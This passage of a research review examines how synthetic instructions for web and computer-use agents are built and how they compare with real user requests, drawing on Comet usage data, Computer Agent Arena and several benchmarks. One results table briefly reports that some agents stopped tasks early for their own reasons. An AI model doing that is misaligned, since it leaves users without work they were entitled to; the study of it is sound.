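Later work mostly replaced the yes-or-no question of a match with a score for partial success. Caduri, Efros and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Fact*, break each instruction into its smallest facts. As Cohen and Halpern (2026), in *Small models, big results*, explain the method, "a one-way flight" is one fact, while a flight from London to Kigali is two. Recall is the share of the original's facts that the description implies, and precision is the share of the description's facts that the original implies. The two are then combined into a single score, F1:

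F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the original is "book a business-class flight to Paris" and the model writes "book a flight to Paris", precision is 1 and recall is about two thirds, which gives an F1 of 0.8. The score is high even though the model's instruction omits the cabin class and could lead to an economy booking, so F1 scores are not match rates. When used to decide whether two instructions match, the method agreed with people somewhat better than the 2024 judge did, with a kappa of 0.51 against 0.40 on the same pairs.

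Cohen and colleagues used this score to test whether a small model, which could run on a phone, can write the instruction in stages. The model first summarises each step, using the screens before and after as well. A separately trained version then writes the instruction from the summaries. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B scored 0.75 on Mind2Web with this method, and 0.66 when it processed the whole recording at once. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.73, which is practically a tie with 0.75 because repeated scoring of the same output varied by almost as much as the difference.

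The summaries still left out 16% of the facts in the original instructions, and the second stage dropped 18% of the rest. Of the facts in the final descriptions, 8% were invented, and 20% of the remainder had been in the summaries but were not part of what the user was asked to do.

When the team first trained the second stage on the full original instructions, the second stage learned to make up details, because the instructions contained details that were missing from the summaries. The team fixed this by deleting those details from the training examples. The descriptions became more accurate, but a labeller trained this way has also learned to leave out any part of an instruction that doesn't show up in the summary.

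Cohen and colleagues then had experts describe 100 recordings from AndroidControl, a large dataset of people using phone apps. The staged system scored 0.60 against the original instructions and 0.70 against the experts' descriptions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.64 to 0.72. They attribute the difference to noise in the original labels, some of which were certainly faulty. But one of their examples of noise, the "delete all emails" instruction, is a perfectly reasonable request. The models were better at writing what a person would write after watching the recording than at recovering what someone had asked for beforehand.

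Two newer datasets get closer to people's own intentions. For *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded novices thinking aloud as they did open-ended tasks in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. Models were given the screen recordings without the sound and had to choose the user's immediate goal from four options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 71%, or 65% when it had to choose the right answer over each wrong one in separate comparisons. Choosing from four options is easier than writing an instruction, and the goals were short-term ones, such as making a progress bar, within tasks the researchers had set. But the correct answers came largely from what people said they were doing at the time, and the recordings include changes of mind that a demonstration of a fixed task would not.

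*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used two months of phone logs from 90 people, collected in 2024. When someone switched apps, they filled in a short statement of what they were doing. Small models trained on the data were almost perfect at dividing a sequence of actions into separate intentions, but their descriptions of those intentions had an average similarity of about 0.5 to what the users had written. The measure compares numerical representations of the two texts, and identical texts would score 1. In a review of 100 correctly divided sequences, most of the low scores came from descriptions that were too general or left out details. Models not trained on the data, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 0.32 or less, though they also had to divide the sequences themselves and often did so incorrectly.

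Separating tasks seems to be less of an obstacle with a newer model, GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues cut up recordings of real work sessions and shuffled the pieces, so that up to 15 tasks were mixed together. Their system sorted the activities back into tasks with a score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect. It also recovered about 75% of the steps, compared with 30% for the best earlier method. They did not test whether it could recover the original request, and none of these newer studies repeats the 2024 match test with a current model. The gap between fulfilment and match may have narrowed since then, but some recordings will still lack the necessary information.

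### When there was no goal

All of these tests assume that the user had a goal, but an explorer's session may not have one. The rule-based program in OS-Genesis presses whatever buttons it finds, without a goal. NNetNav's explorer does simulate a task for its persona, but nobody records that task, so there is nothing to compare the label with. In both cases the labeller supplies the goal, so a match rate from human recordings can't be applied to labels for these sessions. The tendencies behind the labeller's errors probably do carry over. For example, a labeller that names the exact article when labelling a person's session will likely do the same for a program's.

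*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which models look at a series of screenshots and suggest what the user will want next. Some of the sessions are only idle browsing, without a goal, and the correct answer for those is to suggest nothing. A model that invents an average of one intention per idle session loses about 41% of its overall score.

Predicting a future request differs from describing a past one, but a labeller could also be allowed to say that a session had no purpose. NNetNav's labeller has to write an instruction. If the explorer has only scrolled through a page of desk lamps, "Show me the desk lamps" would pass the outcome check, and the session would enter the training set as a customer's request.

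## What do people ask these agents to do?

The goals that labellers supply are guesses about what someone might want, whereas usage data shows what people wanted from the agent they had. The most detailed public breakdown of requests to a browser agent is in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, the study of Perplexity's Comet browser. Its data cover hundreds of millions of interactions between 9 July and 22 October 2025. The researchers picked 100,000 of the agent's users at random and sorted all their requests into categories.

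The researchers counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as a calendar. They excluded questions that needed only a web search. They also removed the sample requests that Comet shows to new users, so nearly everything left should be a real request in the strict sense.

### Topics and tasks

To create the categories, the researchers used a program to group a sample of requests by meaning, then merged, split and trimmed the groups. A classifier then gave each request one topic, one subtopic and one or more of 90 tasks. For instance, a request to unsubscribe from frequent promotional emails has productivity as its topic and email management as its subtopic, and involves two tasks, finding emails and unsubscribing.

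Productivity was the largest topic, with 36% of requests. Learning had 21%, media 16%, shopping 10%, and careers and travel about 7% each. The ten largest subtopics were:

| Subtopic | Share of all requests | Most-used site, with its share of the subtopic | Share of the top five sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | 13% | Coursera, 18% | 61% |
| Shopping for goods | 9% | Amazon, 43% | 62% |
| Research | 8% | YouTube, 18% | 39% |
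| Document and form editing | 8% | Google Docs, 67% | 79% |
| Account management | 7% | Perplexity, 10% | 28% |
| Social media and messaging | 7% | Instagram, 21% | 69% |
| Email | 6% | Gmail, 70% | 85% |
| Spreadsheets and data | 4% | Google Sheets and related apps, 79% | 88% |
| Programming | 4% | GitHub, 31% | 48% |
| Professional networking | 4% | LinkedIn, 93% | 96% |

The most common single task was help with course exercises, which appeared in 9% of requests. People asked the agent to play online games (2.4%) almost as often as they asked it to search for flights (2.6%), although flight search is a standard example in research on web agents.

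About 55% of requests were personal, 30% were for work and 16% were for education. The largest subtopic in personal use was shopping for goods. In work use, it was document editing, followed by networking and job hunting. Courses made up 84% of educational use.

The study also reports that the ten most common tasks represent 55% of requests. That figure is the sum of the ten tasks' shares, so it counts a request twice if it involves two of them. For example, a research request usually involves both finding sources and summarising them, and both tasks are in the top ten. The ten tasks belong to six subtopics, whose sizes imply that at most 44% of requests involved any of the ten. Demand is still concentrated, but more than half of the requests involved only less common tasks.

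The classifier also made mistakes. On 1,000 hand-labelled requests, it chose the same topic as the human annotators 89% of the time and the same subtopic 83%. When it had the subtopic right, it agreed on the task 81% of the time, so it got both right for about two thirds of requests (0.83 × 0.81 ≈ 0.67). The annotators had disagreed with each other about the topic or subtopic of 370 of the 1,000. The order of research and document editing in the table therefore means little, but errors of this size are unlikely to have made coursework or email look common if they were rare.

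### How many sites an agent needs to know

Five destinations received 43% of all requests: Google's document apps (12%), email services (11%), LinkedIn (9%), YouTube (7%) and Amazon (3%). The top 16 received 64%.

Requests are concentrated on far fewer sites in some subtopics than in others. YouTube accounted for 90% of requests about films and videos, and the top five music sites accounted for 97% of requests about music. A developer who wanted an agent to be good at professional networking could explore LinkedIn thoroughly and ignore nearly all other sites.

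Account management requests, by contrast, are spread across many sites, because people want to change settings, register, log in and manage files wherever they have an account. The top five sites handled only 28% of these requests, and no other site had more than about 3%. To cover them, an explorer would have to visit a very large number of settings pages, or the agent would have to generalize from a few. Requests for shopping for services and project management are similarly scattered, with the top five sites handling 35% and 37% of them, respectively.

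### What an explorer can reach

Murty and colleagues took NNetNav's 15 live sites from the WebVoyager benchmark. They sorted the instructions from the live and practice sites into twenty-odd intents per site. These intents don't match Comet's topics, so comparing the sites is easier than comparing intents with topics.

Four of the 15 live sites (Amazon, Google Maps, Coursera and GitHub) are among the 16 that Comet's users relied on most. Together, those four received just under 10% of Comet's requests. The other eleven, which include Allrecipes, BBC News and Wolfram Alpha, each received about 1% or less, so all 15 account for at most about a fifth of Comet's requests. The 15 sites don't include Google Docs, email, LinkedIn or YouTube.

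This reflects the benchmark more than exploration-first collection. NNetNav needs only a starting web address, and a developer could give it LinkedIn's. But the explorer was not allowed to log in to live sites, and without an account it would find little of what people do on LinkedIn.

Email, calendars, documents, spreadsheets, account management, project management and courses make up 41% of requests to Comet, and these tasks usually require an account or private files. Professional networking and social media bring the total to 51%.

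This is an inference from two studies, neither of which makes the comparison. The Comet study does not report which requests needed a login, so the estimate is based on what each subtopic usually involves. It could be too high because some documents and course material are public, or too low because it leaves out requests in other subtopics that need an account, such as many job applications.

The tasks may differ even where the sites overlap. An explorer without an account can browse Coursera's catalogue and read course descriptions, so a labeller will write instructions about finding a suitable course. But across all course sites, 73% of requests from Comet's users involved help with exercises, which are normally open only to people who have enrolled.

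The restrictions do less harm where people mainly want information. Of requests about flights and other transport, 93% involved searching and only 9.5% involved booking. For lodging, the figures were 93% and 5.5%. Of requests about goods, 72% involved searching for products, 20% involved adding something to a basket, and fewer than 5% involved a purchase. An explorer that searches a lamp shop, sorts by price and fills a basket is doing roughly what these shoppers asked for, even if it doesn't buy anything.

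In other subtopics, users often want the agent to submit something. About two thirds of job-hunting requests involved completing an application, and a third of social media requests involved writing a post or message. Among email requests, 31% involved deleting messages or unsubscribing, but only 10% involved sending anything. An explorer with a mailbox could therefore learn a good deal about email without sending any.

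The practice sites, where the explorer could log in, produced nearly half of NNetNav's pairs (4,695 of roughly 10,300). Some of these pairs match real demand, because one site is the administration side of an online shop, and the equivalent pages at Shopify received about 3% of Comet's work requests. The other four sites are a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a map, so there is still no mailbox, office suite or course platform.

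Developers can build practice versions of those too, but they have to fill them with believable content. An explorer in an empty inbox won't produce an instruction about unsubscribing from newsletters. The content limits which instructions the explorer can produce, so a developer who invents 20 emails has already made some guesses about what people will ask.

An agent's performance depends on which sites its training data covers. In Murty and colleagues' tests, an agent trained only on pairs from live sites completed 9.6% of WebArena's forum tasks, while one trained on pairs from the practice sites, including that forum, completed 26.3%.

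### Whose requests these are

A third of Comet's users had access before the public launch on 2 October, and they made two thirds of the agent requests. The first people to get access were subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and some people from a waiting list. They made about nine times as many requests per person as those who got access at the launch, though they had about five times as long to make them.

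Occupation considerably affects what people ask for. Learning made up 43% of students' requests but only 14% of those from managers and entrepreneurs. Travel made up 35% of requests from people in hospitality, compared with 6% for people in digital technology. University students got access a month before the general public, at the start of the academic year, and Perplexity promoted Comet on campuses. Students made roughly 16% of all agent requests, and would account for about a third of those about learning. The timing of their access may partly explain the large share of requests about courses.

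People's requests also changed as they got used to the agent. Travel and media were more common among first requests than among requests overall, while productivity, learning and careers were less common. People may try an agent on a flight search and only later give it access to their documents. If so, data from first requests would overstate how often regular users ask for the tasks that an explorer can reach without an account.

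Five of the six authors work for Perplexity, and outsiders cannot check the underlying requests. The trade site PPC Land raised this problem about the 2026 study of Perplexity's newer agent, noting that a vendor would want such results to circulate. The concern applies more to claims about time saved than to a list of topics, since a company choosing flattering results would probably not report that the most common task was help with course exercises. But the researchers also decided what counted as a request and where to divide the categories, and those decisions affect each category's share of requests.

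The largest uncertainty is what people wanted but didn't ask for. The agent in this study could work in only one web environment at a time, and the data don't show how many people wanted it to compare prices across five shops, for example, but never tried. The data stop on 22 October because the next day Perplexity began introducing a more capable version that could handle several tabs.

Yang and colleagues compared requests to Perplexity's search product with requests to its newer agent, Computer, by matching both to a US database of occupations that describes work at several levels of detail. They found that 23% of requests to Computer involved at least one task, at the most detailed level, that never appeared in the same users' searches. At the level of broad work activities, the figure was under 1%. This suggests that a more capable agent changes the specific tasks people delegate much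 more than the general areas they work in. Topic shares from Comet may therefore stay useful for longer than task shares, although the study compared an agent with search, not with another agent.

### Has the mix changed since 2025?

There does not seem to be a later breakdown of Comet's requests, or a similar one for a rival browser agent. The 2026 figures cover other kinds of agents and use different categories, so any difference from Comet's figures could reflect the product, the users or the categories as easily as a change over time.

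Computer is the most closely related agent, since it comes from the same company. It can browse, write code, create files and use outside services for long periods without supervision. Yang and colleagues classified 100,000 requests made between late February and late May 2026. Research and analysis made up 26%, and creating documents and other assets 19%. In about a third of cases, the user expected a structured product such as a document, website, spreadsheet or body of code.

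On Comet, the research subtopic made up 8% of requests, and document and spreadsheet editing together made up 12%. Both shares are higher on Computer, but that doesn't show that either kind of work has grown. People have little reason to use Computer to add something to a basket or find a video, so such requests would make up a smaller share there even if nobody's habits had changed.

Arena published a breakdown of one week of tasks on its test platform. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, and debugging added 8.9%, so programming made up about a quarter of tasks, compared with 4% on Comet. Research and lookup, planning and brainstorming, and work with images or video each made up 10% to 11%, and creating documents made up 9%. Arena's agents have a command line, which 41% of sessions used, and a place to store files, so programmers have good reason to use them. About a quarter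 of sessions used no tools, and Comet's researchers would not have counted those requests.

OpenAI's Codex began as a programming tool, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* reports that software work is still its most common use among individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own staff. But knowledge workers make up about 20% of Codex's more than five million weekly users, and their numbers are growing over three times as fast as developers', according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). They mainly use it to create things like reports and spreadsheets.

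In the four weeks before 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex, compared with 17% of users with organisational accounts. The mix of users could change quickly as others join. Legal and recruiting staff at OpenAI hardly used Codex in January, but by early May it was producing about three quarters of the AI-generated text in departments like theirs.

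Research and document writing are prominent in all of these sources, while shopping and social media stand out only in the browser. The sources do not establish a trend, but if people increasingly want a finished file from an agent, instructions based on browsing will cover less of what they ask for. A labeller working from a record of an explorer clicking through a site can describe tasks such as finding an item or changing a setting, but not writing a ten-page report, unless the explorer wrote one.

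The tools that developers make for agents also provide some indirect evidence. *How are AI agents used?* examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Over the same period, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use, as estimated from downloads.

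The study counted downloads and did not observe whether agents used the tools or what people asked for. Installing these tools often takes some technical skill, so the figures probably exaggerate the demand for programming. The rise in tools that change things is more relevant to explorers, because their safety rules tend to forbid making changes. However, much of that rise came from general-purpose tools for operating a browser or computer, which an agent can use just as easily to look something up.

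## Are real requests shorter, vaguer or harder?

Published product logs show what people ask agents about, but not how they word it. The best public source on wording is Computer Agent Arena, the test platform that Wang and colleagues built.

A visitor chooses Windows or Ubuntu and sets up a desktop. Visitors can use one of more than 600 prepared starting points, such as a browser open on a particular site, and can also upload their own files. They then type a task, and two anonymous agents attempt it at the same time on identical cloud computers, with a limit of 50 steps. The visitor watches both recordings, votes for one agent or declares a tie, and marks whether each agent got the task right.

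The platform converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If agents A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, then

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest of the 12 agents, with 1167 points to GPT-5's 1002, so it should win about 72% of their contests. Even the best agents were right only about half the time. All 12 date from 2024 or 2025.

The team collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201. It paid the 821 Prolific participants £6 an hour and asked them for tasks they cared about. People who need a task to get paid may well invent one. But an appendix counts only 682 valid votes from Prolific. If that refers to the final set, the 237 unpaid visitors cast the other 1,519, or more than six each. Payment would then matter less than the number of paid users suggests, but a small group of enthusiasts would have written most of the tasks.

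The team also removed tasks that needed an online account or a payment. About half of the requests to Comet probably need an account or private files, so the arena's tasks leave out a lot of what people want from agents.

### Are they shorter and vaguer?

The arena's instructions average about 17 words. Wang and colleagues found that these instructions were shorter than those in three benchmarks (OSWorld, WebArena and WebVoyager), had nearly twice the perplexity, and more often had no single right answer. They conclude that people often give agents short, underspecified requests.

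Perplexity measures how unusual the words in a text are. The version used here looks at each word separately and ignores the order:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ))

where N is the number of words in the instruction and P(wᵢ) is roughly the share of all words in the collection that are the word wᵢ. Wang and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of ambiguity, but it is a poor measure of that. Take an eight-word instruction in which every word has a probability of 1 in 100. Its perplexity is 100. If a product name with a probability of 1 in 25,000 replaces one of the words, the perplexity doubles to about 199, although the instruction has become more specific.

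Spelling mistakes have the same effect. In one of the arena's published tasks, the user asks an agent to encrypt a PDF, but misspells "encrypt" and chooses a random string of letters as the password. Both strings are rare, so they raise the perplexity, but there is little doubt about what the user wants. Benchmarks built from templates, like WebArena, tend to repeat the same words, so the difference in perplexity mostly reflects the arena's more varied vocabulary.

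The finding about right answers is better evidence of vagueness. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, classified each instruction by whether it had several valid outcomes or depended on personal taste. Benchmark designers usually avoid such tasks because a program has to check the results, which explains some of the difference. But developers of synthetic data often avoid them for the same reason. OS-Genesis, for example, tells its labeller not to write requests for summaries.

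Wang and colleagues also looked at why agents failed and found that requests often left out details such as where a file was. Agents that worked only through the screen typically guessed instead of asking.

These comparisons are all between user-submitted tasks and benchmarks. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the average length of NNetNav's or OS-Genesis's instructions with the arena's, though the lengths would be easy to count.

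### What people leave out

An instruction that is vague on paper can be clear to someone looking at the same screen. In *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2025) recorded 40-minute sessions in which ten people at a US university told a human assistant what to do on the web. The participants worked on open-ended tasks, such as buying an outfit for a formal event, and gave 1,885 spoken instructions across 107 tasks, or about 18 per task.

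Many of the instructions were short and depended on context. "Select the cheapest one" makes sense if the assistant can see the list, and "click the last item" if the assistant remembers what the person looked at earlier. People also changed their minds as they learned more, for example after reading a product's reviews. Some began to use shortcuts. One participant gave step-by-step directions for entering flight dates, but later used a single instruction for hotel dates.

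The best system, built from models available in early 2025, got every instruction right in 12.1% of tasks. The rate could be this low even if the individual instructions were not very hard. If its mistakes were independent, an assistant that got 89% of instructions right would complete about 12% of tasks with 18 instructions (0.89¹⁸ ≈ 0.12).

The participants did not choose their tasks, which came mostly from a list that GPT-4o had generated. They were also talking to a person, and probably expected more understanding than they would from software. So the study is evidence of how instructions develop during a session, but not of what people want or how they would type a request to an agent.

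In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people write requests to actual products, OpenAI's Operator and a similar agent called Manus. Most participants used chatbots regularly but had never used an agent. The researchers assigned each participant two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development.

The participants did not know how much to write. Some thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others wrote a very detailed first message because they were afraid the agent would go wrong. The study doesn't report how many people did each, but it suggests that an average length can be misleading. If half of a group writes 5 words and the other half writes 29, the average is 17, though nobody wrote close to that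 many.

Some preferences were also hard to express. Several people wanted to choose their own flights because the right choice depended on a combination of air miles, stops and departure times. Others knew only that they wanted "better images" on a slide. These people may not be able to write a complete instruction until they see some options.

People also leave out what they expect an assistant to know about them. For *MYPCBENCH*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) started from 2,749 requests that users of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, had described in its online community. They turned some of these into 184 tasks on a simulated computer belonging to Michael Scott, the manager in the sitcom *The Office*. The computer has 17 web apps, already logged in, with thousands of emails, payments and orders.

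In one task, Michael asks what he usually tips on food deliveries. In another, he asks if he can afford two trips he has already booked. Both questions are clear, but only to an agent that can look through his records. An explorer with a new account would find no past tips or booked trips.

These tasks are better evidence of what people ask for than of how they ask. The researchers worked from paraphrases, rewrote the requests to fit Michael's life, and needed each one to have a result they could check. The six sample instructions in the paper are 19 to 40 words long, all above the arena's average, but the original requests may have been much shorter.

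### Why a labeller leaves less open

Unlike someone making a request, a labeller already knows what the agent found. If an explorer has put a particular lamp in the basket, the labeller can name the lamp, its colour and its price. Labellers in the 2024 recovery test similarly named the exact news article a user had opened.

Suppose an explorer in the lamp shop searches for "desk lamp", sets a maximum price of $40, opens the page for the Norra LED lamp, picks black, and adds it to the basket. The table shows an invented but typical label for this session, followed by three requests that the same clicks could satisfy.

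| Instruction | Words | When the black Norra would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Find a desk lamp under $40 and add the black Norra LED lamp to the basket" | 16 | Never |
| "cheap desk lamp pls" | 4 | The customer was thinking of $15 |
| "I need something to read by at night" | 8 | The customer reads in bed and needs a clip-on light |
| "another one like last time" | 5 | The last one was white |

The label is about as long as the average arena instruction, but it is unusual because it leaves the agent no choices to make. An agent trained on the label learns to find a named product. To handle the other three requests, it would also have to decide what counts as cheap, think about where people read, or check an earlier order.

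The tendency is not universal. GPT-4's descriptions in the recovery test were often too general, and a labeller might also leave out the colour here. But leaving it out at random is different from leaving it out because the customer doesn't care, hasn't decided, or assumes the agent knows. The recording contains no evidence of any of these situations, so a labeller would have to imagine one.

An explorer also has no user to talk to. A person who types "cheap desk lamp pls" can answer a question about price, but neither NNetNav nor OS-Genesis records a user answering questions. Their training pairs therefore include no examples of an agent clarifying a vague request with the person who made it.

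### Does vagueness make a task harder?

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 74 tasks from two benchmarks and had a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, reword each one as four different people might ask for it: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a busy professional. The tasks themselves stayed the same. The agent saw only the new wording, though it could ask the simulated user questions.

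Nine agents met an average of 69% of the requirements with the original instructions, but 44% with the reworded ones. They scored lowest on the older adults' requests (40%) and highest on the experts' (50%). Each agent's scores for its best and worst groups differed by 10 to 13 percentage points, almost as much as the best and worst agents' scores differed on the same group's requests.

Missing information was not the main cause. Of the 2,664 runs with reworded requests, 1,230 scored lower than the same agent had on the original. Li and colleagues gave each of these a primary cause:

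| Main cause of the lower score | Share of the 1,230 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user mentioned but got it wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the requirement | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped early because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early for its own reasons | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the user mentioned | 2.1% |

The first row probably includes some hidden vagueness, since a user can mention a requirement without being clear about it. The third row isn't really failure. If a cautious user asks to see a draft before the agent sends anything, an agent that stops at the draft has done what the user wanted, but the benchmark's checker still requires a sent message. Some of the apparent difficulty therefore comes from grading agents on a different request from the one the user made.

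The users in this experiment were simulated, and real people may leave out more. Li and colleagues cite a study in which 451 people took over the role of simulated customers in another benchmark. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents do better by asking questions when a request is vague. In Computer Agent Arena, agents that asked one or two questions had the highest win rates, while those that asked none or many did worse. This is only a correlation. Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator, two of the stronger agents, were good at asking for missing details, and they might have won many of those votes anyway.

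Li and colleagues tested the effect more directly by forcing one agent, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before acting. This didn't help on the reworded requests, where its score went from 43.4% to 42.1%. A question helps only if it is about the missing information, and when agents were free to choose, only 24% of their questions concerned something the user had left out. On the original versions of tasks that required an action, such as sending an email, the forced question lowered the score from 58% to 47%, because the simulated users' replies added conditions that weren't in the original task.

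### Requests that cannot be carried out

People also ask for things that don't exist or that a site won't allow, like the unlisted telephone number in WebArena. In WorkArena++, a benchmark based on office software, 26 of the 185 harder test tasks are infeasible, and the agent should recognise the problem and tell the user.

Accurate labels written after the fact can't include such requests. Suppose an explorer searches the lamp shop's website for a telephone number and finds none. The labeller will describe what happened, perhaps as "Open the contact page", and the instruction won't mention the telephone number.

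OS-Genesis can produce impossible instructions by accident, since its broader goals are guesses. But any examples that stay in the training set mostly show an agent failing at the task rather than explaining that it can't be done.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) provides a small piece of evidence on what happens when training data contain only successes. To build its dataset, A3-SYNTH, a model explores a site and writes tasks about things it found there before a second run attempts them, so the instructions are not retroactive. Only the successful attempts are used to train a smaller model. On WorkArena++, training raised the smaller model's score on filtering tasks from 2% to 33%, but on the 26 infeasible tasks it went from one correct to none. A difference of one task could easily be chance, but the training clearly didn't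 teach the model to recognise impossible requests. Gemini 3 Pro, which produced the training data, got half of the infeasible tasks right.

It is hard to say how common impossible requests are, because even test sets that start from users' own requests leave some of them out. Jang and colleagues dropped requests that no simulated computer could carry out, such as "call my mom", and Wang and colleagues removed tasks their agents couldn't do through the screen.

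Some requests are possible for a person but not for the agent. In Shome and colleagues' study, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical failure, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people blamed their own computer or lack of experience. An explorer that hits the same block won't complete a task that can be described afterward, so sites that block agents will be rare in the training data.

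### Why counting steps is misleading

Developers often describe the difficulty of synthetic tasks by the number of actions in the recording. Murty and colleagues sorted NNetNav's pairs this way:

| Category | Actions | WebArena sites | Live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Fewer than 5 | 498 (11%) | 1,448 (26%) |
| Medium | 5 to 10 | 2,532 (54%) | 2,369 (42%) |
| Hard | 10 to 20 | 1,164 (25%) | 1,204 (22%) |
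| Very hard | More than 20 | 501 (11%) | 556 (10%) |
| Total | | 4,695 | 5,577 |

They take these figures as evidence that the data include a substantial number of complex tasks. But the number of actions is the sum of two things:

actions recorded = actions the task needs + detours

Only the first part is informative about the task. Suppose the explorer in the lamp shop reads two product pages, goes back, opens the delivery information by mistake, and adds the cheapest lamp to the basket after 12 actions. By this measure, the task labelled "Add the cheapest desk lamp to the basket" would be hard, though a customer could do it in four clicks.

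Lù and Reddy give an example from a shop's administration site. One model used ten actions to open filters and returned the wrong order, while a better-trained version of it found the right order in two actions on the same task. When Jang and colleagues ran six models on their 184 tasks, the models' average number of steps ranged from 43.7 to 69.2, and the model with the highest average was also the least successful.

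NNetNav adds another distortion, because it labels sessions only after every fourth action. A task that needs three actions will therefore come with at least four before clean-up. The clean-up may remove some unnecessary actions, but Murty and colleagues don't report how many of the actions in the final data were necessary.

Comparing averages between datasets is no safer. OS-Genesis trajectories average 6.4 steps, according to Sun and colleagues, and A3-SYNTH trajectories average 7.0. These numbers are close, but OS-Genesis keeps incomplete attempts, while A3-SYNTH includes only successful ones. Lù and Reddy note that failed attempts tend to be longer, so excluding them lowers the average.

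Agents also differ in what counts as a step. In one of Computer Agent Arena's published recordings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet takes a new screenshot between clicks, and each screenshot counts as an action. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, needed only about three steps on average when it succeeded. Wang and colleagues report that arena tasks take more steps than benchmark tasks, but they counted the agents' own steps for arena tasks and the steps in reference solutions for benchmark tasks, so some of the difference could come from unnecessary steps by the agents.

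### Comparing success rates

It is more informative to give the same agent both kinds of task and see how often it succeeds. Lù and Reddy's results allow a rough version of this comparison. Gemini 3 Pro attempted the synthetic tasks in A3-SYNTH and also the human-written WebArena test tasks, on the same practice sites:

| Site | Synthetic tasks completed | Human-written tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
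| Discussion forum | 69% | 75% |
| Code hosting | 71% | 56% |
| Shop | 81% | 34% |
| Shop administration | 81% | 54% |
| Map | 78% | 45% |

On four of the five sites, the synthetic tasks look much easier. The pattern holds when Gemini uses its default amount of reasoning, though its scores are then 3 to 12 points lower.

However, the two columns use different graders. For the synthetic tasks, Gemini 3 Pro judged its own attempts using hints about the expected result, and Lù and Reddy have not checked how often it wrongly accepted a failure. WebArena uses fixed checks written in advance, which are likely stricter, and it includes some impossible tasks. The synthetic tasks are probably easier, but the true gap could be much smaller than the table shows.

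The tasks that end up in training are easier still, because Lù and Reddy discarded the 23% that Gemini failed. A retroactive pipeline has no comparable failure rate, since the explorer isn't given a task. To find out how hard NNetNav's instructions are, someone would have to give them to a new agent on a freshly reset site and grade the results the same way as for human-written tasks.

CoAct-1 completed 60.1% of the OSWorld-Verified benchmark, but visitors to Computer Agent Arena, who submit their own tasks, marked only 41.8% of its attempts as correct. That suggests users' tasks were harder for it, although it received only 110 votes, and visitors may grade more strictly or more leniently than a program. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to CoAct-1 using code for jobs that needed a few clicks. It did well on technical tasks such as debugging, so the users' tasks were harder partly because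 they didn't suit this agent.

The same thing shows up in the separate rankings for arena tasks that do and don't resemble OSWorld's. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent from ByteDance, ranked higher on the 207 similar tasks than on the other 793. Which set of tasks is harder can therefore depend on the agent. An agent trained on retroactive instructions may find real requests harder than other agents do simply because those requests differ from its training instructions.

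## How are diversity and realism measured, and what do the measures miss?

Developers need samples of real requests to measure how much a training set differs from them, but they usually have only the training set. Papers on synthetic instructions therefore tend to report how varied the set is or whether its tasks look plausible to a reader. Other methods compare a set with a reference, and at least two papers have used them on tasks for agents.

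### Distance between instructions

Sun and colleagues turned each OS-Genesis instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then averaged the cosine distance over all pairs of instructions:

D = 2 ÷ (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Here n is the number of instructions, eᵢ is the embedding of instruction i, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts. The averages appear only in a chart. On both phones and websites, OS-Genesis's instructions were further apart on average than those in two task-first sets.

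Human-written instructions also varied a lot, but the actions in human demonstrations did not. Sun and colleagues suggest that people can imagine many tasks but carry them out in a few familiar ways. OS-Genesis's actions were the most varied, which they count as an advantage. That variety may help an agent learn how an app works, but it also makes the recordings less like people's.

A set of instructions can be very repetitive even if the average distance between pairs is high. Suppose a set of 1,000 contains only ten very different instructions, each repeated 100 times. About nine in ten pairs would combine two different instructions, so the set would score about 90% as high as 1,000 instructions that were all equally far apart.

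*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for computer-use agents, avoids this by estimating what share of the tasks are distinct. Its own benchmark scores 0.74, two earlier ones score 0.22 and 0.02, and the repetitive set above would score about 0.01. But the method treats two tasks as the same if either their instructions or their starting screens are nearly identical. If one customer wants to track an order and another wants to return a lamp, and both start on the shop's front page, the method would count their requests as one.

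### Counting intents and websites

For NNetNav, Murty and colleagues had GPT-4o read the instructions for each website and list the common intents, then assign every instruction to one of them. They report the perplexity of the result. The formula is related to the one behind Computer Agent Arena's perplexity figure, but applies to intents instead of words:

perplexity = exp(−Σₖ p(k) log p(k))

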